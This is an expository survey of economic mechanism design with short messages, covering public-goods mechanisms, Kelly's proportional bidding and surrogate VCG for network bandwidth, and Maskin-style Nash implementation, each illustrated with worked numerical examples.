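The quadratic formula for values is only for convenience. The same mechanism works for any differentiable, strictly concave value functions for which the efficient level is positive. The types can therefore have infinite dimension even though each agent sends only one number. In exchange, agents no longer have dominant strategies. Agent 1's best request is 3 − 2m₂, so it depends on what agent 2 sends. (This strong dependence also makes the equilibrium unstable.)

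One number per agent is enough for a public good but not for a market, because personal prices for a public good only have to add up to its cost, while market prices must be the same for everyone. One agent's request can therefore raise a second agent's price and lower a third's by the same amount. This method needs at least three agents. With two, each agent's price could depend only on the other's request, so neither price could change if they always had to add up to a fixed cost.

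### Earlier mechanisms for public goods

Walker's mechanism built on one that Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published in 1977. Their mechanism also uses one number per agent and sets y equal to the sum of the requests, but it divides the cost differently. In a standard version, each agent pays an equal share of the cost plus a penalty that grows with the distance between its request and the average of the others' requests. Each agent also receives a refund that depends on how much the others' requests differ from one another. With at least three agents, the refunds can make total payments always equal the cost.

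The penalty raises or lowers the cost to agent i of increasing its request. With a penalty strength of γ, agent i's best request satisfies

aᵢ − y = 2 + γ(mᵢ − y/3).

Adding the three equations cancels the penalty terms, so y is again 4, but the agents split the cost differently. Agents 1 and 3 each pay 8 + 1/(2γ), and agent 2 pays 8 − 1/γ. If γ is 1, agents 1, 2 and 3 pay 8.5, 7 and 8.5. If γ is 0.1, agents 1 and 3 pay 13 each and agent 2 receives 2. Agent 1 values the protection at only 12, so it would be better off with no protection and no payment.

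Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, prove that their mechanism has equilibria, so its efficiency theorem is not vacuous. The theorem assumes that consumers act as price takers in the markets for private goods and choose their messages strategically only for the public good.

The mechanism can leave agents worse off than they started, which Healy and Mathevet consider a major drawback. They cite a theorem of Hurwicz that explains why later designers aimed for Lindahl allocations. Under a mild continuity condition, a mechanism whose Nash equilibria are always Pareto efficient and leave nobody worse off must implement Walrasian or Lindahl allocations. In Walker's mechanism, an agent can always cancel the others' requests, which brings both the level of the good and the agent's own payment to zero, so no equilibrium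 can leave an agent worse off than it would be without the good.

Hurwicz designed mechanisms for both markets and public goods in *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979). For a public good, each agent announces two numbers, a quantity and a price, and the budget balances even outside equilibrium. Walker reduced this to one number per agent by having each agent's request affect both the level of the public good and the other agents' prices.

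### Feasibility away from equilibrium

A balanced budget doesn't guarantee that every agent can afford its payment. Suppose the requests in Walker's mechanism are (0, 5, 0). The level of protection is 5, and the prices are 7, 2 and −3. Agent 1 pays 35 for protection that it values at 12.5, agent 2 pays 10, and agent 3 receives 15. The payments add up to the cost of 30, but agent 1 may not have 35. The mechanism can also produce an impossible level of protection, such as −3 units when each agent requests −1.

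Schmeidler's mechanism has the same problem with private goods. Total purchases always equal total sales, but the mechanism can require an agent to sell more than it owns. Such outcomes cannot occur in equilibrium under the assumption that everyone ends up with positive amounts, but they matter if agents are still searching for the equilibrium.

Several later mechanisms use a second number per agent, mainly to make equilibrium easier to reach. In a mechanism that Kim published in 1993, each agent requests an amount of the public good and predicts its level. Each agent pays a penalty of half the square of its prediction error, and its prediction also affects the other agents' prices. Van Essen and colleagues describe this mechanism as a special case of one that Chen published in 2002.

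In the flood protection example, the equilibrium requests in Kim's mechanism are (1/3, 4/3, 7/3), and everyone predicts 4. The prices are again 1, 2 and 3. If agent 1 instead predicts 5, it pays a penalty of 0.5, and the other two agents' prices each rise by 1/3. The agents then pay a total of about 27.17 for protection that costs 24. The mechanism has to dispose of the extra money, and other mistakes can make the total payments less than the cost.

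Healy and Mathevet avoid this with a public-goods mechanism in which each agent makes a request and also guesses a neighbour's request, scaled by a constant. With at least five agents, they can balance the budget for all messages by adding terms to the payments. These terms don't affect incentives because each agent's term depends only on the others' messages. But they don't require agents' holdings to stay positive, so a balanced budget again doesn't mean every agent can pay.

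Van Essen and Walker (2015), in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods*, make every outcome feasible by limiting what agents can propose. They begin with a buyer and a seller, who each name a price and a maximum quantity. The buyer cannot offer more money than it has, and the seller cannot offer more of the good than it owns. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade the smaller of the two quantities at the average of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade.

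For example, if the buyer offers to take up to 5 units at a price of 3 and the seller offers up to 4 units at a price of 2, they trade 4 units at 2.5. An agent who proposes only trades it would accept cannot end up worse off, whatever the other agent proposes. Van Essen and Walker extend this mechanism to public goods with any number of participants and keep these properties.

The drawback is that the mechanism also has undesirable equilibria. If the buyer and seller both propose a quantity of zero, neither can start trading alone, so no trade is an equilibrium. Many other equilibria have too little trade. In the public-good version, the Lindahl equilibrium is the only *strong* equilibrium, meaning no group of agents can all gain by changing their messages together. The mechanism therefore fully implements Lindahl allocations only if agents can coordinate their messages.

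The following table compares the mechanisms for one good besides money.

| Mechanism | Type of good | Numbers per agent | Nash equilibrium outcomes | Budget or trades balanced out of equilibrium | Always feasible for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves and Ledyard, 1977 | Public | 1 | Efficient, but generally not Lindahl | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz, 1979 | Public | 2 | Lindahl | Yes | No |
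| Schmeidler, 1980 | Private | 2 | Walrasian | Yes | No |
| Walker, 1981 | Public | 1 | Lindahl | Yes | No |
| Kim, 1993, and Chen, 2002 | Public | 2 | Lindahl | No | No |
| Healy and Mathevet | Public | 2 | Lindahl | Yes, with at least 5 agents | No |
| Van Essen and Walker, 2015 | Public | A price and a quantity | Lindahl and many others | Yes | Yes |

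## One-number bids for sharing a divisible good

The capacity of an internet link is a divisible good, like the 9 units of irrigation water. Users' value functions for data rates are private, and thousands of users may share a link, so a practical mechanism needs very short messages. In 1997 Frank Kelly proposed a mechanism in which each user bids one number. It divides the link efficiently only if users ignore their own effect on the price. Later designers kept the one-number bid but changed the payments so that selfish users can reach the efficient division in a Nash equilibrium. With n agents, these mechanisms use n numbers, one fewer than a market needs. The drawbacks are that agents pay different prices for the same good and their payments leave the group.

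### Kelly's proportional bids

In Kelly's mechanism, agent i bids an amount of money wᵢ and pays it. The price per unit is the total of the bids divided by the supply,

μ = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/9,

and agent i receives wᵢ/μ units, so shares are proportional to bids. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, point out that the price depends only on the total of the bids, so the network doesn't have to identify its users or even count them.

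An agent who takes the price μ as given chooses its bid w to maximise v(w/μ) − w, so it buys until its marginal value equals the price. With b = (1, 2, 2), the agents bid 1, 4 and 4, the price is 1, and the resulting division (1, 4, 4) is efficient.

An agent who understands the price formula can do better. If the other two agents bid a total of 5, agent 2 nets 4 by bidding 4. If it bids 2.3 instead, it gets only 2.84 units but lowers the price to 0.81, and nets 4.44.

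To find the equilibrium, let W be the total of the other agents' bids. Agent i then chooses w to maximise v(9w/(w + W)) − w. Setting the derivative to zero gives

vᵢ′(xᵢ)(1 − xᵢ/9) = μ.

Agent i behaves like a price taker whose marginal value is reduced by a percentage equal to its share of the good. Agents with large shares hold back the most, so some of the good moves from large users to small ones.

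In the example, the equilibrium bids are about 1.06, 2.27 and 2.27. The price falls from 1 to 0.62, and the division is about (1.70, 3.65, 3.65). The total value is 17.89 instead of 18, a loss of 0.6 percent, but the seller's revenue drops from 9 to 5.6.

### Why the loss is at most 25 percent

In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value at equilibrium is at least three quarters of the maximum. This holds for any number of agents and any value functions that are increasing, concave and never negative.

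In equilibrium, sᵢ(1 − fᵢ) = μ for every agent i who receives some of the good, where sᵢ is the agent's marginal value and fᵢ is its share. The agent with the largest share f therefore has the highest marginal value, s = μ/(1 − f), and no agent who receives some of the good has a marginal value below μ.

The next step is to replace each value function with its tangent at the equilibrium quantity. This leaves the equilibrium total unchanged and can only raise the best possible total. Each tangent starts at or above zero. Lowering it to start at zero subtracts the same amount from both totals, so it cannot raise the ratio of the equilibrium total to the best possible total. The worst case therefore occurs when the value functions are straight lines through the origin.

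With straight lines, the best division gives all 9 units to the agent with slope s, for a total of 9s. The equilibrium total is at least 9fs + 9(1 − f)μ. Dividing by 9s and using μ/s = 1 − f gives a ratio of at least

f + (1 − f)² = 1 − f(1 − f).

The product f(1 − f) is never more than 1/4, so the loss is never more than 25 percent.

The loss approaches 25 percent when one large user competes with many small ones. Suppose agent 1 values every unit at 2 and many small users value every unit at 1. Agent 1 should get all 9 units, for a total value of 18. In equilibrium the price is close to 1, and agent 1 buys only 4.5 units, where 2(1 − 4.5/9) = 1. The total value is then 9 + 4.5 = 13.5.

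Adding more agents therefore doesn't remove the loss unless every share becomes small. If the largest share is 10 percent, the formula shows that the loss is at most 9 percent. The actual loss can be much smaller, such as about 0.006 percent with ten copies of each of the three agents and 90 units.

### One bid for a whole path

Data on the internet usually crosses several links. The 75 percent guarantee still holds if users submit a separate payment for each link, but it fails if each user makes a single bid for a whole path. Yang and Hajek (2007) give two examples of this failure in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*.

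In the first, one long-distance user needs every link in a chain, and each link also has one local user. Suppose there are 81 links of capacity 1, the long-distance user values its rate at 9 per unit, and each local user values its rate at 1 per unit. Giving all the capacity to the local users creates the maximum total value, 81. But in equilibrium the long-distance user gets 0.9 of every link and each local user gets 0.1, so the total value is 16.2, or 20 percent of the maximum.

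The local users lose because they free-ride on one another. A higher bid from any of them lowers the long-distance user's rate on all 81 links, but the bidder benefits on only one. Together the local users bid 0.09, while the long-distance user bids 0.81. With longer chains and a suitably higher value for the long-distance user, the loss can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

The second example has no equilibrium. Two links have capacities of 5 and 8. A long-distance user and the local user on the larger link value their rates at 1 per unit, and the local user on the smaller link values its rate at 1/8. In the only candidate for an equilibrium, the long-distance user and the local user on the larger link each get 4 units and pay 2. But if that local user bids nothing, the smaller link still limits the long-distance user to 5 units, so the local user gets the larger link's remaining 3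 units free and nets 3 instead of 2.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, propose an alternative for networks that is fully efficient when users take prices as given and limits the efficiency loss when they do not.

### Why longer bids would not help

Johari and Tsitsiklis show that if all agents must pay the same price per unit, longer bids can make the outcome far worse. The shortness of the bids therefore does not by itself explain the loss in Kelly's mechanism.

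Suppose each agent submits a whole demand curve, and the mechanism picks the price at which total demand equals the supply of 9 units. Agent 1 values every unit at 11 and agent 2 values every unit at 2, so agent 1 should get everything, for a total value of 99. If agent 1 submits the curve 9 − 8p (or zero when that is negative) and agent 2 submits 8.1 − 0.1p, the price is 1. Agent 1 then gets 1 unit and agent 2 gets 8, for a total value of only 27.

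This is a Nash equilibrium. Agent 2's demand hardly responds to the price, so agent 1 would have to raise the price from 1 to 11 to get a second unit, and would gain nothing at that price. Agent 2 would have to pay a higher price on all 8 of its units to get slightly more. Johari and Tsitsiklis, adapting an argument by Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer, find that equilibria of this kind can be arbitrarily inefficient. One-number bids prevent them by limiting the curves that agents can submit. Kelly's bid w is equivalent to the demand curve w/p, which always responds to the price.

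Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that no one-number mechanism with a single price has a better guarantee than Kelly's, provided that the mechanism is smooth, agents can demand any quantity at any price, and each agent's utility is concave in its own bid. All such mechanisms divide the good in proportion to the bids and differ only in the price. For example, if the price were the square of the total bid per unit, the guarantee would fall from 75 percent to about 66 percent.

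### Running VCG on surrogate utilities

One-number bids can achieve full efficiency if agents can pay different prices. Yang and Hajek, and independently Johari and Tsitsiklis, found the same way to do this. Rajiv Maheswaran and Tamer Başar had already dealt with a single link, as had Yang and Hajek (2006) in *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*.

The mechanism replaces each agent's unknown value function with a *surrogate utility* from a simple family. With logarithms, it works as follows:

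1. Each agent i sends one number θᵢ.
2. The mechanism treats θᵢ log x as agent i's value function and maximises the sum of these surrogates. Agent i therefore gets the fraction θᵢ/(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) of the good, as in Kelly's mechanism.
3. Agent i makes the VCG payment computed from the surrogates, which is the surrogate value that the others lose because agent i is present.

If S is the sum of all the messages and S₋ᵢ is the sum without agent i, then removing agent i would multiply everyone else's quantity by S/S₋ᵢ. Each other agent's surrogate value would rise by θⱼ log(S/S₋ᵢ), so agent i pays

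pᵢ = S₋ᵢ log(S/S₋ᵢ),

where log is the natural logarithm.

In the example, the equilibrium messages are θ = (1, 4, 4), which give the efficient division (1, 4, 4). Agent 1 pays 8 log(9/8) ≈ 0.94 and nets 1.06. Agents 2 and 3 each pay 5 log(9/5) ≈ 2.94 and net 5.06.

To check that agent 1 cannot gain by changing its message, hold the other messages at 4 and 4. By varying θ₁, agent 1 can obtain any quantity x below 9, for which it pays 8 log(9/(9 − x)). Its marginal cost, 8/(9 − x), rises with x, while its marginal utility, 1/√x, falls. The two are equal at x = 1, so net utility is highest there. Sending 2 instead of 1 would bring 1.8 units but lower net utility to 0.90, and sending 0.5 would bring 0.53 units and lower it to 0.97.

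In Kelly's mechanism, asking for more raises the price of every unit the agent buys, so agents ask for less than they otherwise would. Under surrogate VCG, an agent who asks for more pays extra only for the additional units. The boundary of agent 1's budget set is curved, and its slope at the equilibrium quantity is the efficient price.

### Matching one slope

A surrogate only has to match the true slope at the equilibrium quantity. The surrogates in the example do this without being close to the true curves. Agent 1's true value for 1 unit is 2, while the surrogate log x assigns it a value of 0, but both functions have a slope of 1 at that quantity.

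This works for any smooth concave value functions. Let x be an efficient division in which everyone receives something, and let each agent send

θᵢ = xᵢvᵢ′(xᵢ),

so that the surrogate's slope θᵢ/xᵢ equals the true slope. The true slopes are equal at x, so the surrogate slopes are too, and the mechanism chooses x. The payment rule gives agent i a reason to maximise its own true value plus the others' surrogate values. That sum is also concave, and all its slopes are equal at x, so agent i cannot improve on x by sending a different number.

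Agent 3 would also send 4 if its true curve were flat beyond 5 units. Under ordinary VCG, that change would lower agent 2's payment, but surrogate VCG uses the logarithm to compute agent 3's value for larger quantities, so agent 2 pays 2.94 in either case. These payments differ from the true VCG payments, but they still give the right incentive at the margin.

The agents no longer have dominant strategies. If agents 2 and 3 each sent 2 instead of 4, agent 1's best message would rise from 1 to about 1.61. Johari and Tsitsiklis note that in this setting no mechanism with one-number messages can be fully efficient in dominant strategies.

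Surrogate VCG needs three numbers for three agents, while the market mechanism needed four because everyone had to pay the same price. Under surrogate VCG, agent 1 pays 0.94 per unit and the others pay about 0.73. The mechanism collects 6.82 in total, which it cannot simply return to the agents.

The planner can change this total by choosing a different family of surrogates. Yang and Hajek consider functions of the form θx^(1−α)/(1 − α), with the logarithm as the case α = 1. In the example, every choice of α leads to the same division, (1, 4, 4), but the payments differ:

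| α | Surrogate | Equilibrium messages | Agent 1 pays | Agents 2 and 3 each pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2θ√x | (1, 2, 2) | 0.97 | 3.42 | 7.80 |
| 1 | θ log x | (1, 4, 4) | 0.94 | 2.94 | 6.82 |
| 2 | −θ/x | (1, 16, 16) | 0.89 | 2.22 | 5.33 |

With α = 1/2, the surrogates happen to be the true value functions, so the payments are those of ordinary VCG. As α approaches zero, each agent's payment approaches the efficient price times its quantity, and the total approaches 9. As α goes to infinity, the payments approach zero. At a high α, an agent gets its equilibrium quantity almost free but would have to pay a great deal for even slightly more. A group with no outside seller could use a high α to keep most of its money, though the payments would never reach zero.

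### Equilibria that rest on a bluff

Surrogate VCG always has an efficient equilibrium, but it may also have inefficient ones. Johari and Tsitsiklis describe one in which a user claims such a high marginal value that everyone else gives up competing for the good.

Suppose three identical agents each value x units at 10x − x²/2, so marginal value falls from 10 at zero to 1 at 9 units. They should get 3 units each, for a total value of 76.5. But if agent 1 sends 90 and the others send 0, agent 1 gets all 9 units, and the total value is only 49.5.

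No agent can gain by changing its message. Agent 2 would have to pay 90/9 = 10 per unit for the first small amount and more per unit after that, while its marginal value starts at 10 and falls. Agent 1 pays nothing, because its presence takes no surrogate value from agents who sent 0. It would get all 9 units for free with any positive message, so it has no reason to send a lower one.

The bluff cannot work if at least two agents have unlimited marginal value at zero, as with square-root utility functions. Both then receive a positive share at equilibrium. Each one's true marginal value must equal the other's surrogate marginal value, and the mechanism makes the two surrogate marginal values equal, so all four are the same. That common value acts as the price for everyone else, and the division is efficient. On a network, Yang and Hajek require every link to have two such users who use only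 that link.

When real agents don't meet this condition, the planner can add fictitious ones. Suppose the planner enters a fictitious message of 0.01 in the example with three identical agents. If agents 2 and 3 send 0, agent 1 now pays a little for what it takes, and its best message is about 9.1, whereas before any positive message was equally good. Agent 2 could then buy a small first amount for only about 1 per unit, so it would enter and the bluff would fail. The fictitious agent takes a little of the good, but its share shrinks to zero as its message approaches zero.

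### Sending a demand and a price

Sinha and Anastasopoulos object that surrogate VCG doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome, because of these extra equilibria. In their mechanism, agent i sends a demand yᵢ and one price per constraint. Sharing the 9 units involves only one constraint, so agent i sends a single price pᵢ.

If the demands add up to 9 or less, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise the mechanism scales the demands back, almost exactly in proportion, until they fit. Demands of 3, 12 and 3 would bring about 1.5, 6 and 1.5 units. Let q be the average of the prices that the other agents named. Agent i pays

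qxᵢ + (pᵢ − q)² + ηqpᵢ(9 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)²,

where η is a positive constant. The first term charges agent i a price that only the others' messages can change. The second is a fine for naming a different price from theirs. The third is a fine for naming a positive price when some of the good is left over.

These terms rule out every inefficient equilibrium. If the agents named different prices, at least one agent's price would be above the average of the others' prices. That agent could reduce its fine by naming the average instead, so in equilibrium all prices are equal. If that common price were positive and some of the good were left over, an agent could lower its price by ε. This would cost it only ε² on the second term and save it an amount proportional to ε on the third, so it would gain if ε were small enough. So if the price is positive, the agents use the whole supply. Each agent also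 adjusts its demand until its marginal value equals the price. Together these are the conditions for efficiency.

The bluff fails here because it would require two different prices at once. If agent 1 got all 9 units, its marginal value would be 1, so the price would have to be 1. But at that price agents 2 and 3 would each want 9 units too, and could get more by raising their demands.

In the square-root example, everyone names a price of 1, the demands are (1, 4, 4), and the agents pay 1, 4 and 4. Sinha and Anastasopoulos then refund the money in amounts that depend only on the other agents' messages, so the refunds don't affect incentives. With three agents, each refund is half of what the other two pay in equilibrium, so agent 1 gets back 4 and the others get back 2.5 each. After refunds, agent 1 receives a net 3 and agents 2 and 3 each pay a net 1.5, so the budget balances. With at least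 five agents on every constraint, a longer refund formula balances the budget for all feasible demands, even out of equilibrium.

These guarantees require a longer message, six numbers in total instead of three. The total still grows only in proportion to the number of agents if their routes don't get longer. With 1,000 agents who each use three links, it is 4,000 numbers, however complicated their value functions are. The result also assumes that everyone gets a positive amount in the efficient division and that at least two agents share each constraint. The bluff example meets both conditions, so the extra numbers solve a problem that surrogate VCG with logarithms does not.

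### Users who share a data stream

If two people watch the same live video, a network can send one stream over the links they share and split it later. The group then uses only as much capacity as its most demanding member. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2013) extend the approach to this case in *Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks with intergroup competition*.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 watch the same video and agent 3 watches another. The constraint is then

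max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ ≤ 9.

With the usual value functions, the efficient rates are about 6.23 each for agents 1 and 2 and 2.77 for agent 3. The total value is 21.63 instead of 18, because two agents can use the same capacity.

Capacity is a private good between groups and a public good within each group, so the prices combine market prices with those of a Lindahl equilibrium. Agent 3 pays 1.20 per unit, while Agents 1 and 2 have personal prices of 0.40 and 0.80, which add up to the same 1.20. A member whose rate is below the group's maximum pays nothing towards that link, so members are tempted to let others pay. Even so, all of the mechanism's equilibria are efficient, and its messages consist of demands and prices.

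Radio interference is a local public good (or nuisance), since a transmission affects only receivers within range. In *Local public good provisioning in networks*, Sharma and Teneketzis (2012) design a mechanism for such cases. It reduces to Hurwicz's public-goods mechanism when every action affects everyone, but generally uses much smaller messages. Setting the irrelevant effects to zero in Hurwicz's mechanism would unbalance its budget. Their mechanism keeps the budget balanced for all messages, provided that each user's action affects at least three users, including that user.

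### Messages that reach only neighbours

All these mechanisms assume that a central computer, or every agent, receives all the messages. In a large network, delivering them can be a burden even if each is short. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Distributed Mechanism Design for Network Resource Allocation Problems*, let agents communicate only with their neighbours, so each agent's allocation and payment must depend only on messages from its neighbourhood.

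An agent needs to know the total demand on a link, including demands from agents it never hears from. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *Distributed Mechanism Design for Multicast Transmission*, solve this with "summary" messages. Suppose the three agents sharing 9 units stand in a line, and agent 1 hears only from agent 2. Agent 2 sends its own demand, 4, and a summary of the demand beyond it, which is agent 3's demand of 4. Agent 1 adds them to find that the others want 8 units. In a longer line, each summary would add the next agent's demand to that agent's own summary, so the totals would pass from neighbour to neighbour.

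Selfish agents might pass on false totals, so each agent pays a fine equal to the square of the error in its summary. A neighbour also repeats each agent's demand, so the agent cannot manipulate its own estimate of the total.

The size of each agent's message depends on the number of its neighbours, not on the size of the whole network, and the total again grows in proportion to the number of agents. All equilibria are efficient, but the messages are more complicated. For shared data streams, each message has eight parts, including prices, copies of neighbours' demands and the number of agents who want their group's highest rate, and several of these parts are lists. The design guarantees that the allocation fits within the links' capacities in equilibrium, whereas Sinha and Anastasopoulos's central mechanism guarantees this for every combination of messages.

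### When each agent is small

In a very large network, the planner may not need to correct for agents' influence on prices. With ten copies of each of the three agents and 90 units to share, an agent of the first kind would pay 0.994 for its 1 unit under surrogate VCG with logarithms, which is close to the efficient price of 1.

In *Mechanism Design for Large Scale Network Utility Maximization*, Zhang and Vasal (2020) show that ordinary VCG payments also approach the price times the quantity as the number of agents grows, so their mechanism charges agents that amount directly. The most any agent can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/I², where I is the number of agents. A second version adds a payment rule to whatever algorithm already allocates the network's capacity, without changing the algorithm.

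Zhang and Vasal motivate their work by pointing out that an entire utility function carries "infinitely many messages." But their model assumes a finite set of possible types, which rules out most concave functions, so an agent only needs to name one item on a known list.

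## Cutting down Maskin's mechanism for general social choice rules

The mechanisms for markets and public goods can use short messages because prices describe the outcomes their designers want. A planner may have different goals, such as matching students to schools or choosing a site for a well. Maskin found one mechanism that works for a very wide class of goals, but each agent has to report everyone's preferences. Agents report much less in later mechanisms, and in one that runs in stages they never report a utility function.

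### Monotonicity and no veto power

An *alternative* here is a complete outcome, which in the example with 9 units means what each agent gets and pays. A social choice rule is *monotonic* if a desirable alternative x stays desirable after any change in tastes where every alternative an agent now prefers to x is one that agent already preferred to x.

Every rule that a planner can fully implement in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. Suppose some messages form an equilibrium with outcome x. Then no agent prefers to x any alternative it could get by changing its own message. This remains true if tastes change in the way just described, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and the rule must still accept x.

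A rule that equalises net utilities fails this test. With the usual value functions, agents 2 and 3 would each pay 2 to agent 1, and everyone would net 6. Suppose the first tenth of a unit becomes worth 2 more to agent 2, while further units are worth the same as before. This change doesn't make agent 2 prefer any new alternative to its 4 units, but equality now requires it to pay 3.33 instead of 2. The rule therefore no longer selects the old outcome, so no Nash mechanism can implement it.

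Monotonicity is very restrictive in voting. Maskin and Sjostrom report that if voters may rank the candidates in any strict order and at least three candidates can win, a monotonic rule that always picks a single winner must be dictatorial. Rules that may accept several alternatives can be monotonic without being dictatorial. One such rule accepts an alternative unless another is better for everybody.

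A rule has *no veto power* if it accepts any alternative that all agents, or all but one, rank first. This condition always holds when there are three or more agents who all want more of some good, because no two of them have the same favourite alternative. It can fail in voting, for example under the Borda count. With four candidates, each voter gives 4 points to their favourite, 3 to the next, and so on. If two of three voters rank Ann first and Bob second, while the third ranks Bob first and Ann last, Bob wins by 10 points to 9, even though all but one of the voters rank Ann first.

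If there are at least three agents and a social choice rule satisfies monotonicity and no veto power, then some mechanism fully implements the rule in Nash equilibrium. Maskin stated this theorem in a 1977 working paper without a complete proof, and others supplied one in the 1980s.

### The canonical mechanism

In the *canonical mechanism*, which proves the theorem, each agent announces the types of all agents, an alternative, and a whole number from 1 to n. The outcome depends on how far they agree:

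1. If all agents announce the same types and the same alternative, and the alternative is desirable for those types, the mechanism chooses it.
2. If exactly one agent dissents from such an agreement, the mechanism looks up the type that the others announced for the dissenter. If an agent of that type would not prefer the dissenter's proposal to the agreed alternative, the dissenter gets its proposal. Otherwise the agreed alternative stands.
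3. In all other cases, the numbers select one agent, who gets the alternative it named.

Suppose each of the three agents again starts with 3 of the 9 units, and the planner wants the Walrasian outcome, in which agent 1 sells 2 units at a price of 1 and the others buy one each. If everyone reports this outcome and the true types, agent 2 nets 7. Agent 2 would prefer 5 units for a payment of 1.5, which would net 7.44, but the mechanism doesn't allow this because agent 2 would gain from it according to the curve that agents 1 and 3 reported for agent 2. The mechanism would allow 5 units for a payment of 2, but then agent 2 would net only 6.94. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to report the Walrasian outcome and the true types.

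A shared lie usually isn't an equilibrium. Suppose all three agents report a b of 1.6 for agent 2 instead of 2, along with the matching Walrasian outcome, which gives agent 2 about 3.05 units. Agent 2 can now dissent and ask for one more unit for an extra payment of 1. The unit would be worth only 0.85 to an agent with a b of 1.6, so the mechanism grants the request. But it is worth 1.06 to agent 2, who therefore gains by dissenting. If nobody wants to dissent from a lie, monotonicity ensures that its outcome is desirable for the true types too.

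When agents disagree more widely, the mechanism uses their numbers to pick a winner. It divides the sum of the numbers by n, and the remainder identifies the winner, with zero standing for agent n. If three agents send 1, 2 and 2, the total is 5, the remainder is 2, and agent 2 wins. Agent 1 could have won by sending 3 instead, and so could agent 3. Because any agent can win by changing its number, this *modulo game* has an equilibrium only if at least n − 1 agents are already getting a favourite alternative. In that case, the no-veto-power condition makes the outcome desirable.

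Each message contains n types, so the agents together send n² types. If a type can be any continuous concave function, three agents send nine infinite-dimensional objects. Maskin and Sjostrom acknowledge the "enormous amount of information" involved, but they are interested in which rules a planner can implement at all.

### Fewer types, then sets instead of types

Much of the information that Maskin's mechanism collects is repeated. Saijo (1988) proved in *Strategy Space Reduction in Maskin's Theorem* that each agent needs to report only its own type and that of the next agent in a circle. Each agent also names an alternative, which need not be optimal, and a whole number up to n. The planner still receives a report of each agent's type from a neighbour as well as from the agent itself.

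The number of reported types falls from nine to six with three agents, and from a million to 2,000 with 1,000 agents. Saijo's proof also covers any set of alternatives, including the infinitely many ways to divide 9 units, whereas Williams's earlier proof needed an extra restriction for infinite sets. But each message still contains two whole utility functions, so its dimension is infinite.

To judge a dissenter's proposal, the planner needs to know only which alternatives the dissenter does not prefer to the agreed one, not the dissenter's complete ranking. In McKelvey's *Game forms for Nash implementation of general social choice correspondences* (1989), each agent therefore announces an alternative, two sets of alternatives and the number of an agent. With 1,000 alternatives, a strict ranking takes about 8,530 bits, while a set takes at most 1,000, one for each alternative.

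With a divisible good and money, replacing a ranking with a set may not make the message any smaller. When agent 2 has 4 units and has paid 1, the alternatives it does not prefer are those where its value minus its payment is at most 7. On the boundary of this set, the payment for each quantity y is v₂(y) − 7, so the boundary determines agent 2's whole value function up to a constant. Without quasilinear utility, a single boundary reveals less, but it is still a curve. McKelvey shows that for some rules, including the Walrasian and Lindahl rules, an alternative and a vector of numbers can replace the sets.

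### Budget sets that are just large enough

The sets can often be much smaller. Suppose three agents are choosing among five sites for a well, and the planner will accept any site unless another is better for everybody. To verify site A, an oracle can divide the other four sites among the agents and have each confirm that it prefers none of its share to A. Agent 1 might check B and C, agent 2 D, and agent 3 E. Each agent's share, together with A, is its budget set. There are 5 · 3⁴ = 405 such messages, so nine bits are enough, even though each agent may rank all five sites.

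Segal (2007) generalises this idea. A *budget equilibrium* consists of an alternative and, for each agent, a budget set containing nothing the agent prefers to that alternative. Budget equilibria can verify every desirable alternative exactly when the rule is monotonic, which Nash implementation also requires. For monotonic rules, there may be an even shorter way to verify an alternative.

Suppose a single agent faces three alternatives, and the planner accepts any alternative that the agent likes at least as much as one of the other two. The agent can confirm that A is acceptable without saying whether it likes A at least as much as B or at least as much as C. No budget set can express this, because a set containing B would reveal that the agent doesn't prefer B to A, and likewise for C.

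Segal excludes such cases with a condition called *intersection monotonicity*. It requires ordinary monotonicity and, roughly, that if A remains desirable when an agent comes to prefer B to A, and also when the agent comes to prefer C to A, then A remains desirable when the agent comes to prefer both B and C to A. The rule with three alternatives violates this condition. For rules that satisfy it, every message that verifies that an alternative is desirable also reveals a budget equilibrium supporting that alternative, so budget equilibria are the shortest way to verify desirability.

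The condition holds for exact and approximate efficiency, for matchings that no group wants to leave, and for allocations in which nobody envies anyone else. To find the smallest sets that still verify an alternative, Segal shrinks one agent's set as far as possible, then the next agent's, and so on. This is the earlier procedure of widening a message so that more types accept it.

### Two agents describe the budget sets

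In a Nash mechanism, agents who know the whole environment can announce budget sets in place of an oracle. In Segal's 2010 one-stage mechanism, agents 1 and 2 each announce a budget equilibrium, and every agent names an alternative and a whole number from 1 to n. If they all agree, the mechanism chooses the alternative they named. If one agent challenges it, that agent's proposal succeeds only if it lies in their budget set, as described by another agent. A modulo game settles wider disagreements.

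In the market example, agents 1 and 2 announce a price of 1 and the Walrasian trades. Agent 2 may then switch to 5 units for a payment of 2, but not for 1.5, because only the first trade is in the budget set that agent 1's message gives agent 2. Two agents have to describe the budget sets because a single agent could enlarge its own.

Agents 1 and 2 may announce only budget equilibria that verify the rule. If they could announce budget sets containing only the agreed alternative, no challenge would succeed and any alternative could be an equilibrium. With the restriction, agents who all agree are in equilibrium only if none of them prefers anything in their budget set to the agreed alternative, which proves that the alternative is desirable.

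The mechanism works for any rule that satisfies intersection monotonicity and no veto power, with at least three agents. If verification takes V numbers and an alternative takes D, the total is

2V + nD.

Since no one-stage Nash mechanism can use fewer numbers than verification, the minimum lies between V and 2V + nD.

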